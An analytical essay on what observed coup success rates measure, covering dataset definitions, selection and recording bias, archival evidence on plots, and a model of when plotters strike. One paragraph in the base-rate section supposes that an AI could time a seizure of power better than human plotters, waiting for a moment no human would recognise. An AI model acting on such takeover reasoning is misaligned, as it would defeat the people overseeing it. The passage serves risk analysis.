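# What the observed success rates of coups and uprisings measure

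## Why a success rate depends on which cases are counted

About half of the coup attempts on record since 1950 succeeded. The usual source for this is *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which presents a dataset built from fourteen earlier lists and newspaper archives. It counts 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, and Powell and Thyne call it a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. An uprising is a challenge to authority from below. It can be an armed rebellion or mass campaign by people outside the state, or a mutiny, in which soldiers, sailors or police revolt against their superiors. Success rates for uprisings raise the same problems as those for coups.

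The share of attempts that succeed has barely changed as the list has grown. The working paper *coups and regimes*, which uses the same dataset extended to 2023, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts, or 49.9%. Powell and Thyne, who still maintain the list, provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the exact totals will probably change.

The 49.7% figure is the share of listed cases that succeeded. It is not the chance that a group of officers who want to overthrow their government will succeed, because a conspiracy has to get through several stages before it can be listed. The figure is also an average over very different situations. In Argentina, 7 of 20 attempts succeeded, while in Haiti 9 of 13 did. Worldwide, 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

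### From opportunity to outcome

An opportunity is a situation in which someone could try to seize power, whether or not they plan to. For example, a colonel who commands a brigade near the capital has an opportunity if the president has cut army pay and will be abroad for a week next month. Most likely nothing comes of it. The colonel may be loyal, content with his career, or deterred by the size of the presidential guard. If he never considers a coup, the opportunity won't appear in news reports.

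Suppose instead that he sounds out two battalion commanders over dinner, and the three agree on a date and a list of buildings. They now have a plot, meaning a plan to seize power that nobody has yet acted on. They may still learn that the air force will not join them, and decide to wait for a better moment that never comes. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) point out in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that people who abandon such plans sometimes talk about them openly years later. Until then, there may be no evidence for a historian to find.

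A government may also arrest plotters before they act, for instance after an officer informs military intelligence. Something like this seems to have happened in Nigeria in 2025. According to the newspaper Premium Times, in *Nigeria: Exclusive - Why I Planned Coup Against Tinubu* (2026), an army colonel, Mohammed Ma'aji, allegedly led a plan to overthrow President Bola Tinubu. The alleged plan collapsed before the public knew of it, and serving and retired officers and some civilians were arrested. When the news emerged in October 2025, officials gave out so little information that many Nigerians thought the plot was a ruse, Premium Times later wrote. In September 2026, the newspaper reported that the defence minister, Christopher Musa, had insisted that the plot was real and said that the suspects were on trial. Even if the courts agree with him, nobody can know whether the coup would have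 succeeded.

Powell and Thyne's list counts a coup plot as an attempt only once the plotters act openly, for example by sending tanks out of the barracks or occupying the television station. Plots that are betrayed or abandoned before then are left out. Once an attempt begins, it succeeds or fails within days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for three days, so theirs counts as a failed attempt.

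Even an overt attempt can go unrecorded. If a colonel's troops surrender at a provincial barracks before noon, the government has a strong reason to deny that anything happened and may well be able to suppress the news. Ben Hammou and colleagues say that outsiders most easily miss attempts that fail quickly or far from the capital.

### Three rates from the same events

An invented example shows how much the success rate depends on where the counting starts. In a group of countries, 1,000 opportunities arise over several decades. Nobody plans anything in 900 of them, and the other 100 produce plots. Plotters abandon 40 of these plots and governments break up another 40, which leaves 20 attempts, of which 10 succeed.

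| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 10 successes ÷ 20 attempts | 50% |
| Success per plot | 10 successes ÷ 100 plots | 10% |
| Success per opportunity | 10 successes ÷ 1,000 opportunities | 1% |

All three percentages are correct, and they describe the same history. The 49.7% is the success rate per attempt, which is the right figure for a diplomat who learns that a coup attempt has begun and wants a first guess at who will be in charge next week. An officer whom conspirators are trying to recruit should care more about the success rate per plot, since he could go to prison for a plot that never becomes an attempt.

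Reliable figures for the other two rates are hard to find, but rough ones exist. Ben Hammou and colleagues searched archives, memoirs and regional newspapers for coup activity in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. They found 13 successes, 9 failures, and 40 plots or rumours that never led to action. Success per attempt was therefore 59% (13 of 22), and success per plot was 21% (13 of 62). The 21% is uncertain because the 62 cases exclude plots that left no trace, which makes the rate too high, and may include rumours with no real plot behind them, which would make it too low.

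Nobody has a list of opportunities, but they can be roughly approximated by country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. *coups and regimes* compares the 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, with more than 12,000 country-years since 1950. That gives about 4 attempts and 2 successes per 100 country-years. The approximation is rough because it counts a calm year in a stable democracy, which may contain no opportunities, the same as a bad year in a country with a divided army, which may contain a dozen.

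Even with a perfect list of opportunities, the success rate per opportunity would be easy to misread. A general who could easily take the capital but has no wish to counts as an opportunity without a success, and so does a lieutenant who wants power but commands only thirty men. A rate of 1% might therefore mean that seizing power is very hard, or that the people able to do it seldom want to. A government protected mainly by the second would have good reason to worry about who commanded its army.

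### What removes cases, and which way the rate moves

Selection bias arises when the cases someone can see differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. A driving instructor might let pupils book the test only when she thinks they are ready, so most of them pass. A beginner who took her pass rate as his own chance of passing tomorrow would be mistaken, because she would not have let him book.

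Conspirators filter their own plots, much as the instructor filters her pupils. They launch only the attempts whose odds they judge good enough, given what they stand to gain and lose. This filtering is called strategic selection. In the invented example, suppose that each of the 40 abandoned plots had a one-in-ten chance of success. If those plotters had also gone ahead, there would have been 60 attempts and, on average, 14 successes, a success rate of 23% instead of 50%. As long as plotters can judge their odds at all, strategic selection makes the observed success rate higher than it would be if every plotter went ahead.

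Coups are rare and succeed half the time, but these two facts do not establish that plotters are highly selective, as *coups and regimes* argues. The conclusion may be true, but the same facts would appear if few officers wanted power and those few faced even odds and struck without much thought. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs evidence about the attempts that people considered and dropped.

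Pre-emption is government action, such as arrests and purges, that ends a plot before launch. It can raise or lower the observed success rate, depending on which plots the police catch. They may mostly catch careless amateurs. If the 40 plots that governments broke up in the example had a one-in-five chance each, letting them run would have produced 18 successes in 60 attempts, or 30%, and the observed 50% overstates the chance of success under a less watchful government. But a conspiracy that brings in more units has a better chance of winning and also has more people who might talk. If governments mainly catch plots of that kind, with a chance of, say, 70% each, letting them run would have produced 38 successes in 60 attempts, or 63%, and the observed rate understates that chance.

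Counting every arrest as a failed coup is reasonable when measuring how plots end, but not when estimating how often plotters would have won had they reached the palace, because an arrest doesn't show whether they would have. A common argument holds that the true success rate must be below one half because so many failures happen out of sight. It counts every arrest as a failure, so it applies only to how plots end.

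Recording bias arises because sources report successes more fully than failures, and failures more fully than plots. If every success in the example is reported but only 8 of the 10 failures are, a researcher will count 18 attempts and calculate a success rate of 56%. In the three Middle Eastern countries, this bias was small for attempts but large for plots. Ben Hammou and colleagues found that other datasets already contained all twelve of Syria's successful coups and nearly all of its failed ones, but the two datasets that cover plots contained only about a quarter of the Syrian plots the researchers found. This suggests that recording bias distorts the success rate per plot much more than the familiar 50% rate per attempt, though the study covered only three undemocratic countries over twenty years and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

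Governments also put false cases into the record. Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their list partly because rulers have a motive to invent or exaggerate them as a pretext for repression. Every invented plot looks like a failed one and so lowers the apparent success rate per plot, while every real plot that goes unreported raises it. Which effect is larger surely varies by country.

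### Choosing a base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a class of past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The rate is easy to calculate, but the right class is hard to choose. Past coup attempts are a sensible class for a coup that began an hour ago, because its plotters, like those in the earlier attempts, wanted power, thought the odds acceptable and avoided arrest long enough to act. Soldiers grumbling in their barracks have not reached that point, so a forecaster who starts from the 50% success rate of past attempts will greatly overestimate their chance of taking power.

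The choice of cases now matters in arguments about artificial intelligence, where people cite past seizures of power both to reassure and to alarm. Those who want to reassure note that coups are rare and that conspirators struggle to coordinate without being caught. On the alarming side, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, discusses small forces that conquered large territories, and grants that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. All three conquerors succeeded, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them without counting the expeditions that failed. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathers reference classes, meaning classes of past cases, as a starting point for estimating the risk from superhuman AI. Any class of human attempts reflects when people chose to act, which is often when they are angry, overconfident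 or afraid of imminent arrest. An AI that weighed its odds might wait through all such moments and act at one that no human plotter would have recognised, so even an accurate human success rate would need correcting before anyone applied it to such a system.

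## What coup records count and what archives add

A base rate for coups depends on the list used, and lists differ widely in how many successful coups they include. The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, counted 225 from the end of the Second World War to the Zimbabwean coup of 2017, according to Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*. Powell and Thyne's list had 245 from 1950 to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders lose power. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has 472 from 1945 to early 2026. The different dates explain only a little of the gap, and most of it comes from different rules about what counts as a coup.

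The success rates differ much less than the counts, because a looser definition adds failures as well as successes. The rate is about 50% per attempt in Powell and Thyne's list and 54% in the Cline Center's.

### What each list includes

Powell and Thyne built their list mainly by excluding cases from earlier lists. They collected 2,141 entries from fourteen of these and matched up duplicates, which left 1,259 alleged attempts. They confirmed 450, rejected 809 and added seven from their own search of the press. Of the rejected cases, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, mostly plots and rumours, nobody had moved openly against the government. In 153, the fighters were insurgents from outside the state. They also rejected 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution does not give him.

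The success rate depends on whose attempts a list counts as coups. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. Several earlier lists counted only attempts by the armed forces, so they would have excluded his. Powell and Thyne argue that a military-only rule biases the record toward successes, because civilians in government often start coups and soldiers then decide whether they succeed.

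*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) sets out the rules for the Center for Systemic Peace's list of coups. The list covers countries with more than 500,000 people and has four categories: successful coups, failed attempts, thwarted plots that officials reported, and alleged plots. To count as successful, a coup must put a new leader in effective control for at least a month. The definition of a coup also requires a substantial change in leadership and policy, so a general who replaces another and keeps the same policies may not qualify.

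Requiring a coup's winners to hold power for a month, rather than Powell and Thyne's seven days, turns some successes into failures. Ben Hammou and colleagues date successful coups in Syria to 28 March, 1 April and 13 April 1962. If each coup displaced the winners of the one before, the first group held power for four days, which fails both tests, and the second held it for twelve days, which passes only the seven-day test.

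The Cline Center records realized coups, failed attempts, and conspiracies that never reached an attempt. It counts coups by a wider range of people, including rebels, and it also counts self-coups. A leader who already commands the army and the police presumably succeeds more often than a colonel does, so including self-coups probably raises the dataset's success rate a little. Since the dataset's second major version, the Center has also required at least two sources for each event, which makes obscure failures and plots harder to include. It can also reclassify events later. For example, it first listed an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 and then reclassified it as a conspiracy.

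*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced Colpus, a global list that separates coups by what they change. In a reshuffling coup, the plotters replace the leader but keep the ruling coalition. In a regime-change coup, they alter the coalition substantially. Researchers had long linked poverty to coups in general, but it predicted only regime-change coups. If the two kinds have different causes, they may well have different success rates too. In that case, the success rate for overthrowing monarchies would be of little use in estimating a general's chances of replacing the chairman of his own junta.

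An older list, *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (McGowan 2003), covers only sub-Saharan Africa but includes plots. It records 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in 48 countries. The table gives the success rate for each list that has worldwide or continental totals.

| List | Period | Successes | Failures | Plots | Success per attempt | Success with plots included |
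|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, extended | 1950–2024 | 245 | 246 | left out | 50% | – |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
| McGowan, sub-Saharan Africa | 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 43% | 24% |

McGowan's 43% is low partly because his list included doubtful cases. When Powell and Thyne checked 199 events from a later version of the list, they rejected 45. About a dozen of these involved no open move against the government, and eight were assassination attempts without evidence of a wider conspiracy. Events like these are nearly always failures, so including them lowers the success rate.

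The last column varies far more than the one beside it. McGowan counts 1.7 plots for every success, and the Cline Center counts 0.6. African officers may have plotted more than others, but the figures also depend on how hard researchers looked for plots and how much proof they required.

### Success rates over time

In Powell and Thyne's data, the share of attempts that succeeded peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then fell until the turn of the century. It rose sharply from 2003. The original and extended lists together give rates for three periods:

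| Period | Successes | Attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 215 | 439 | 49% |
| 2003–2010 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 2011–2024 | 18 | 34 | 53% |

The last row is the extended totals minus the original ones, so it would be slightly off if Powell and Thyne have since corrected any older cases.

After the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, Quartz's article *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reported the change as a trend. Powell and Thyne's list shows that coups have become less common, with about seven attempts a year up to 2010 and fewer than three a year since, but the evidence that they have become more successful is weak. A fair coin tossed 18 times comes up heads at least 12 times in about one trial in eight, and anyone who starts the count in 2003 has chosen that year after seeing where the run of successes began. The later return to 53% is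 what we would expect if the underlying rate had hardly changed.

In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, the recorded success rate fell, and the change was clearer. The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup*, a summary of McGowan's study, gives 21 successes and 41 failures for 1985 to 2001, a success rate of 34%. Subtracting these from McGowan's totals leaves 59 successes in 126 attempts for 1956 to 1984, or 47%. African coups may have become harder to carry out. Foreign reporters and news databases may also have caught more of the small failures in the later period, which would lower the recorded rate even if coups were no harder to carry out.

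Success rates differ modestly between regions. Up to 2010, 56% of attempts succeeded in Asia, 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas and 46% in the Middle East. Europe's rate was 33%, but this is based on only twelve attempts.

The most recent cases include a success and a failure. An elite military unit in Madagascar ousted President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025, as Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* notes. In Niger's capital, Niamey, soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours on 29 August 2026 and lost. Salah Ben Hammou, the lead author of the three-country study, called this a failed coup in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) called it a mutiny by young soldiers.

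The label matters because Powell and Thyne leave mutinies out. Their example is Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food and never challenged the prime minister. When soldiers lose within a day, outsiders may never learn whether they wanted the presidency or better conditions. If the soldiers in Niamey had won and installed a new president, everyone would have called it a coup. Any list that relies on what rebels visibly tried to do will therefore tend to omit some failed coups as mutinies but include all the successful ones.

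Powell and Thyne have provisionally counted Niger as an attempt, but their coming revisions could change this and other entries. Recent additions to the Cline Center's list suggest how much a thorough revision can change. An edition that ran to the end of 2023 had 1,000 events: 443 successes, 352 failures and 205 conspiracies. The February 2026 edition has 161 more: 29 successes, 56 failures and 76 conspiracies. Only 48 of these came from the Center's yearly review of possible new events. The Center found another 47 in Colpus and 66 among the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

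As a result, success per attempt in the Cline Center's list fell from 55.7% to 53.6%. Recording bias would produce this kind of drop, because researchers find the successes early and later add mostly failures and plots. The change is small, though, and Powell and Thyne's revision may add fewer such cases, since they have already considered and rejected 66 of them.

### How many failures are missing

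Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is comprehensive. They describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and their coverage of discovered and alleged plots as more questionable.

Powell and Thyne tested whether their list misses coup attempts in countries with few Western reporters, because about 77% of the sources they cite are New York Times articles. They had found no evidence for 171 attempts alleged in earlier lists, but the compilers of those lists may have had foreign-language sources or first-hand knowledge. If the 171 include real events that the Western press missed, they should be more common in poorly covered regions or in the earliest years. They were somewhat more common in the regions with least coverage, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and there was no clear trend over time.

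Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell himself, later pointed out a flaw in this test. If the earlier lists relied on much the same newspapers, they would have missed the same events, and comparing the lists would not reveal the gaps. The test also compares regions and years, while the success rate depends on whether failures are missed more often than successes, so a list that missed a third of all failures in every region and decade could still pass.

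If all 171 unverified events happened and failed, the success rate up to 2010 would be 227 of 628, or 36%, instead of 49.7%. The real figure is probably well above 36%, because some of the 171 came from researchers who entered the wrong country or year. But this calculation leaves out failures that no researcher ever listed, and finding those requires a search that doesn't start from existing lists.

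### A search from scratch in three countries

Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers carried out such a search for 1949 to 1968. They chose Syria, which had many known coups, Jordan, which had few, and Saudi Arabia, which had almost none. They did not consult any coup dataset while gathering cases, so gaps in the older lists could not carry over into theirs.

They searched newspaper databases in English and Arabic for words such as "coup", "plot" and "rebellion", and for "arrests" and "resign" in case a report had avoided the stronger terms. They read every issue from those years of Keesing's, a digest of world news, and Mideast Mirror, a regional periodical. They also used declassified files from the CIA and the British Foreign Office, histories by specialists, and memoirs, including those of an Iraqi prime minister who might have heard about plots in a neighboring country. They included any event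 that met at least one existing dataset's definition of a coup, and counted a coup as successful if those who carried it out or their allies held power for seven days.

The search produced 62 events: 37 in Syria, 14 in Jordan and 11 in Saudi Arabia. The researchers then compared their results with seven existing lists, the four already described and those of Singh (2014), Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), and Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021). The following totals combine the three countries.

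| List | Successes | Failures | Plots and rumours | Success per attempt | Success with plots included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 6 | 5 | left out | 55% | – |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 7 | 3 | 6 | 70% | 44% |
| Cline Center | 11 | 6 | 6 | 65% | 48% |
| Singh | 7 | 6 | left out | 54% | – |
| Bjørnskov and Rode | 6 | 3 | left out | 67% | – |
| Colpus | 13 | 9 | left out | 59% | – |
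| Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz | 6 | 5 | left out | 55% | – |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 40 | 59% | 21% |

The archival search raised the success rate per attempt slightly, from 55% on Powell and Thyne's list to 59%. The rate should have fallen if the older lists had missed many failures. The number of failures rose from five to nine, but the number of successes more than doubled, from six to thirteen. The press had reported all the extra successes, and each was in at least one earlier dataset. Powell and Thyne's list lacks them mostly because it defines coups more narrowly. For example, the new list counts the sudden resignation of Louay al-Atassi in July 1963, which brought General Amin al-Hafiz to power in Syria. In these three countries, then, the definition of a coup affected the rate per attempt more than missing reports did.

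The percentages in the table range from 54% to 70%, but with so few attempts, one disputed case can change a rate considerably. If the Center for Systemic Peace had scored one of its seven successes as a failure, its rate would be 60% instead of 70%.

The researchers also noted whether each event had appeared in the New York Times or Keesing's, the Western sources that coup researchers use most. The totals below are summed from their tables for the three countries. They count two Syrian events labeled "plot/failed" as failures, which is one reason they differ slightly from the totals above.

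| Outcome | Events found | Reported in the New York Times or Keesing's |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 13 | 13 (100%) |
| Failure | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Plot or rumour | 38 | 13 (34%) |

If the press missed one in five failed coups worldwide, the actual number of failures would be about 308, not the 246 in Powell and Thyne's extended list, and 44% of attempts would have succeeded instead of 50%. This correction is probably too large, because it rests on two missing failures, both doubtful.

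One of them took place in Saudi Arabia in 1951. Captain Abdullah al-Mandili tried to bomb King Ibn Saud's camp, failed to kill the king and fled to Iraq. Ben Hammou and colleagues say it is unclear whether al-Mandili was trying to seize power or only to assassinate the king.

The other is a Syrian case from August 1968, in which the government accused Ahmad Suwaydani of attempting a coup. The Colpus researchers doubted this and classed it as a plot because they could find only reports from a single Lebanese newspaper, published more than a week after the supposed date. The archival team found that the newspaper al-Hayat had described fighting between army units in Aleppo on 14 and 15 August, and that several historians of Syria treat the attempt as real. But some sources place Suwaydani in Lebanon at the time, so the government may have used a real revolt to justify arresting a man who had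 not led it. Powell and Thyne's dataset already included the event.

Ben Hammou and colleagues conclude that the existing records of successful and failed coups are largely adequate. Their numbers support this, at least for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. To bring the worldwide success rate per attempt down to one in three, researchers would have to find about 245 more failures, roughly doubling the number recorded since 1950. Nothing in the three countries' archives suggests a gap of that size.

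### What the archives add about plots

Most of the new information concerns plots, some of them serious. In May 1955 the Saudi authorities uncovered a conspiracy of officers who had trained in Egypt and planned to kill several members of the royal family and declare a republic. The government tried and executed the officers. Neither the New York Times nor Keesing's mentioned the plot.

Jordan faced two plots in September 1951, after the assassination of King Abdullah, and no coup dataset includes either. Colonel Ali Abu Nuwar and a group of nationalist officers planned to fetch Prince Talal from Switzerland and put him on the throne by force. Supporters of Talal's brother Nayef, including the commander of the palace guard, planned to seize the palace for their own candidate.

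These omissions can change the apparent history of a country. The archival team found at least twelve Syrian plots from the 1950s, but the Center for Systemic Peace lists two and the Cline Center three, so Syria looks fairly calm in the major datasets for that decade compared with the next. Measures of instability that combine plots with attempts, which several researchers have used since the 1970s, may therefore partly reflect how closely the Western press followed each country.

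The three countries also differed in how often a conspiracy led to an attempt. In Syria, 18 of the 37 recorded events were attempts, and 12 of those succeeded. In the monarchies of Jordan and Saudi Arabia together, only 4 of 25 were attempts, and one succeeded, when Crown Prince Faisal forced King Saud from power in 1964. Judging by the archives, officers in the two monarchies plotted nearly as often as Syrian officers did, and most of the difference arose before a coup was launched, though historians often praise both countries for having escaped the coups that struck their neighbours.

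The 21% figure is also an average of very different rates. With plots included, the success rate was 32% in Syria and 4% in the monarchies.

### How reliable the 21% is

The figure depends on a count that contains at least one small inconsistency. Ben Hammou and colleagues mention 7 failed attempts in Syria in their text but list 6 in their comparison with other datasets. Their event-by-event table for Syria has 36 entries, while the comparison has 37. Two events labelled "plot/failed" in the table probably explain both differences. The other 34 entries are 12 successes, 5 failures and 17 plots. Counting the two "plot/failed" events as failures gives the 7 in the text. Counting both as plots, and one of them also as a failure, gives the 6 failures and 19 plots in the comparison. If that is what happened, the comparison counts one event twice, and the corrected totals are 13 successes among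 61 events, which is still 21%.

Other cases are close to the line between plot and attempt. In March 1961 the Jordanian authorities stopped a conspiracy that CIA documents attribute to Major General Akash Zabin. Units had already begun to mobilise, yet the new list counts the conspiracy as a plot. Counting it as a failed attempt would lower the success rate per attempt from 59% to 57%. The rate that includes plots would not change, because the event is already in that total.

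Plotters who try again create a more troublesome kind of double counting. The Syrian list has a plot from December 1949 and a successful coup on the 14th of that month. The researchers meant to count only plots that never went into action, so these should be separate conspiracies. But a group that drops one plan in the spring and carries out another in the autumn adds both a plot and an attempt to the count. The 21% figure would then be too low for an officer who wants to know whether his group will ever take power, because an abandoned plan counts as a failure even if the group later succeeds.

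Some of the plots may never have existed. The researchers label two of the Jordanian events as rumours, but removing them barely changes the figure, which becomes 22% (13 of 60). Deliberate invention is a greater concern, and is one of Powell and Thyne's reasons for leaving plots out. Marshall and Marshall put alleged plots in a separate category because the allegations usually involve less formal legal procedures and the authorities often use them to justify repression.

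Two cases from outside the three countries illustrate the difficulty. In 1979 Saddam Hussein used allegations of a coup plot to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling Baath party. In Turkey, courts convicted more than 300 officers over the alleged Sledgehammer plot, and observers now regard the case as part of the governing party's effort to weaken the army. Ben Hammou and colleagues report that many observers questioned both sets of allegations. A researcher would add these two failed conspiracies to the record only if they believed the Iraqi and Turkish governments.

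The type of source gives some guidance about which plots to believe. Abu Nuwar described his plan for Prince Talal in his own memoirs, so a government cannot have invented that account, though he may have exaggerated his part. Secret reports by British diplomats and the CIA had no propaganda purpose at home, though they could have repeated claims from a nervous palace. A ruler's behaviour can also be evidence. After the discovery of an air force plot in November 1962, King Saud grounded his air force and had the batteries taken out of the royal guard's tanks. He probably believed in the plot, because a king who only wanted an excuse to arrest his critics would hardly have disabled his own defences.

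Nobody has checked all 40 plots and rumours in this way. If half of them were false, the success rate would be 13 of 42 conspiracies, or 31%. For the rate to reach 50%, 36 of the 40 would have to be false. Unrecorded plots would lower the rate. If there were twice as many real plots as the researchers found, it would be 13 of 102, or 13%.

McGowan's African list gives a similar result, with a success rate of 43% per attempt and 24% when plots are included. He worked largely from news databases and earlier lists. If those sources missed African plots as often as they missed Middle Eastern ones, a search of the archives would lower his 24%. The Cline Center's worldwide 41% is probably much too high for the same reason. Its list had 6 plots in the three Middle Eastern countries, while the archival search found 40. Ben Hammou and colleagues warn against assuming that coverage is better elsewhere.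 Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia restricted their press, but they also mattered to Western governments and readers during those years, and plots in countries that attracted less attention may have left even fewer traces.

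## How choosing when to strike changes the success rate

Most of the conspiracies that left traces in the Syrian, Jordanian and Saudi archives never became attempts, in some cases probably because the plotters decided their chances were too poor. We can use a small model to calculate how much this strategic selection raises the success rate per attempt.

### When an attempt is worth making

Consider a colonel who could attempt a coup. Success would be worth B to him, and failure would cost him C. Not trying is worth S, which includes his present career and any chance of a better opportunity later. If his chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and he acts if this is at least S. Rearranging gives the condition

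p ≥ (S + C) ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is his attempt threshold, the lowest chance of success at which he is better off trying. It rises if the punishment for failure gets worse or his present life gets better, and falls if power becomes more valuable to him.

Suppose B is 5, C is 3 and S is 0. The units don't matter, because only the ratios affect the threshold, which is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. At that chance, the colonel's expected gain (0.375 × 5) and expected loss (0.625 × 3) are both 1.875.

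To get from one colonel to a success rate, we need to know how often opportunities with a good chance of success come up. Most opportunities are probably poor ones, so suppose the chance of success, p, has the density 4(1 − p)³ across opportunities. A density describes how common each value is, and this one is highest at zero and falls quickly as p rises. The average chance is 20%. The share of opportunities with a chance of at least t is (1 − t)⁴, and their average chance is (1 + 4t) ÷ 5.

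With a threshold of 37.5%, plotters act on 153 of 1,000 opportunities and succeed 76 times, a success rate of about 50%. If they had acted on all 1,000, they would have succeeded 200 times, a rate of 20%. Here, choosing when to strike raises the success rate from 20% to about 50% without any change in the government or the army.

The next table changes the plotters' situation and leaves the spread of chances alone.

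| Situation | Threshold | Share of opportunities taken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37.5% | 15% | 50% |
| Harsher punishment (C = 5) | 50% | 6% | 60% |
| Plotters expect dismissal if they wait (S = −1) | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| Plotters expect the full punishment even if they wait (S = −3) | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Harsher punishment halves the number of successful coups, from 76 to 38 per 1,000 opportunities, but raises the share of attempts that succeed from 50% to 60%. Comparing only the success rates would therefore make the harsher government look easier to overthrow.

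The last row describes an officer who believes that the police will arrest him next week whatever he does. He has nothing to lose by trying, so he acts on any chance of success, however small. If only one opportunity in ten belongs to such an officer and the rest belong to ordinary plotters, these desperate officers make 42% of all attempts, and success per attempt falls from 50% to 37%.

### Different odds behind the same 50%

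A success rate of 50% can occur whether plotters take every opportunity or very few. Suppose that chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that everyone with an opportunity takes it. Half of the attempts succeed, because the average chance is 50%. Now suppose that opportunities are worse than in the original example, with an average chance of 10% and a density of 9(1 − p)⁸, and that plotters act only when their chance is at least 44%. They take one opportunity in 200, and half of their attempts succeed.

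The observed success rate therefore does not measure how hard it is to seize power. The three cases differ in the share of opportunities that people take, but we cannot measure that share because nobody has counted the opportunities. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) assumes that plotters assess likely outcomes meticulously, but we cannot confirm this from the 50% success rate either.

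The success rate can also barely change while governments become much stronger. The original plotters act only when their chance of success is at least 37.5%. If a new presidential guard halves their average chance from 20% to 10%, giving the same spread of chances as in the one-in-200 case, they act on 1.5% of opportunities instead of 15%. Success per attempt falls only from 50% to 44%, because the plotters keep the same threshold and the guard mostly makes chances that meet it rarer.

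Coup attempts have become much less common, while the share that succeed has not clearly changed. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, note that stronger governments, weaker motives for rebellion or changes in what plotters know could all explain this pattern. The steady success rate is only weak evidence against stronger governments as the explanation, as the presidential guard example shows.

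### The average attempt and the marginal one

In the original example, the average attempt has a 50% chance of success, but plotters accept chances as low as 37.5%. An attempt at that lower limit is called marginal, because the plotters would not have acted if their chance had been slightly worse. When circumstances change, marginal attempts are the ones that appear or disappear.

Suppose a government reduces the punishment for a failed coup, so that C falls from 3 to 2. The threshold drops from 37.5% to 29%, and plotters make 108 more attempts per 1,000 opportunities. Each extra attempt has a chance of success between those two figures, and about a third of them succeed. Anyone who assumed that the new attempts would succeed as often as the old ones would expect 54 more successful coups instead of 35.

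If plotters all require the same minimum chance of success before they act, and they judge their chances correctly, that threshold cannot be above the average success rate. A 50% success rate therefore means that the threshold is somewhere between 0% and 50%. If chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it is 0%. Real plotters don't share one threshold, though. A general with a pension may need much better odds than a captain facing a court martial.

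The average attempt can have the same chance of success as the marginal one if plotters see their chances improve gradually. Conspirators who recruit one battalion at a time and strike as soon as they have enough never get far above their threshold. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters do move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate would then measure only how plotters weigh the rewards against the risks, not anything about the governments they attack. Capozza gives this as the reason the rate is near one half and has barely changed as attempts have become rarer.

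The argument depends on the plotters' odds improving slowly. If the president leaves the country and their chance of success jumps overnight from 10% to 70%, they will strike at 70%, well above their threshold. The argument also depends on the threshold being near 50%. With S at zero, this happens only if winning power would be about as good for the plotters as failing would be bad. It isn't obvious why that should hold on average, since failure can mean execution in one country and exile in another.

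### Plotters who misjudge their chances

So far, the hypothetical plotters have known their exact chances of success. Real plotters have to guess how many units will join them and whether anyone has revealed the plot. Suppose that every plotter in the original example overrates his chance by 20 percentage points. He still acts when he believes his chance is at least 37.5%, but his true chance may be as low as 17.5%. Plotters now take about 46% of opportunities and succeed in 34% of attempts.

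The average attempt by these overconfident plotters is worth 0.34 × 5 − 0.66 × 3, or about −0.3, so on average they would do better never to try. Their attempts succeed less often than those of accurate plotters, but they carry out more successful coups, 158 per 1,000 opportunities instead of 76.

Errors in judging the chances of success lower the success rate even when plotters are right on average. If half of them overrate their chances by 20 points and half underrate them by 20 points, the pessimists mostly don't act, so the optimists make 93% of the attempts. The overall success rate is then 36%, hardly better than if everyone were overconfident. A group that has just decided to act should therefore suspect that it has overrated its chances, even if it has no general tendency to do so.

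Selection thus raises the observed success rate, while misjudgement lowers it. A rate of 50% could come from accurate plotters with a moderate threshold or from overconfident plotters who demand very good odds. For example, if accurate plotters who act when their chances are at least 37.5% succeed half the time, so will plotters who overrate their chances by 20 points and act only when they think those chances are at least 57.5%. Estimates that plotters wrote down before acting might distinguish the two cases, but plotters have good reason not to record them.

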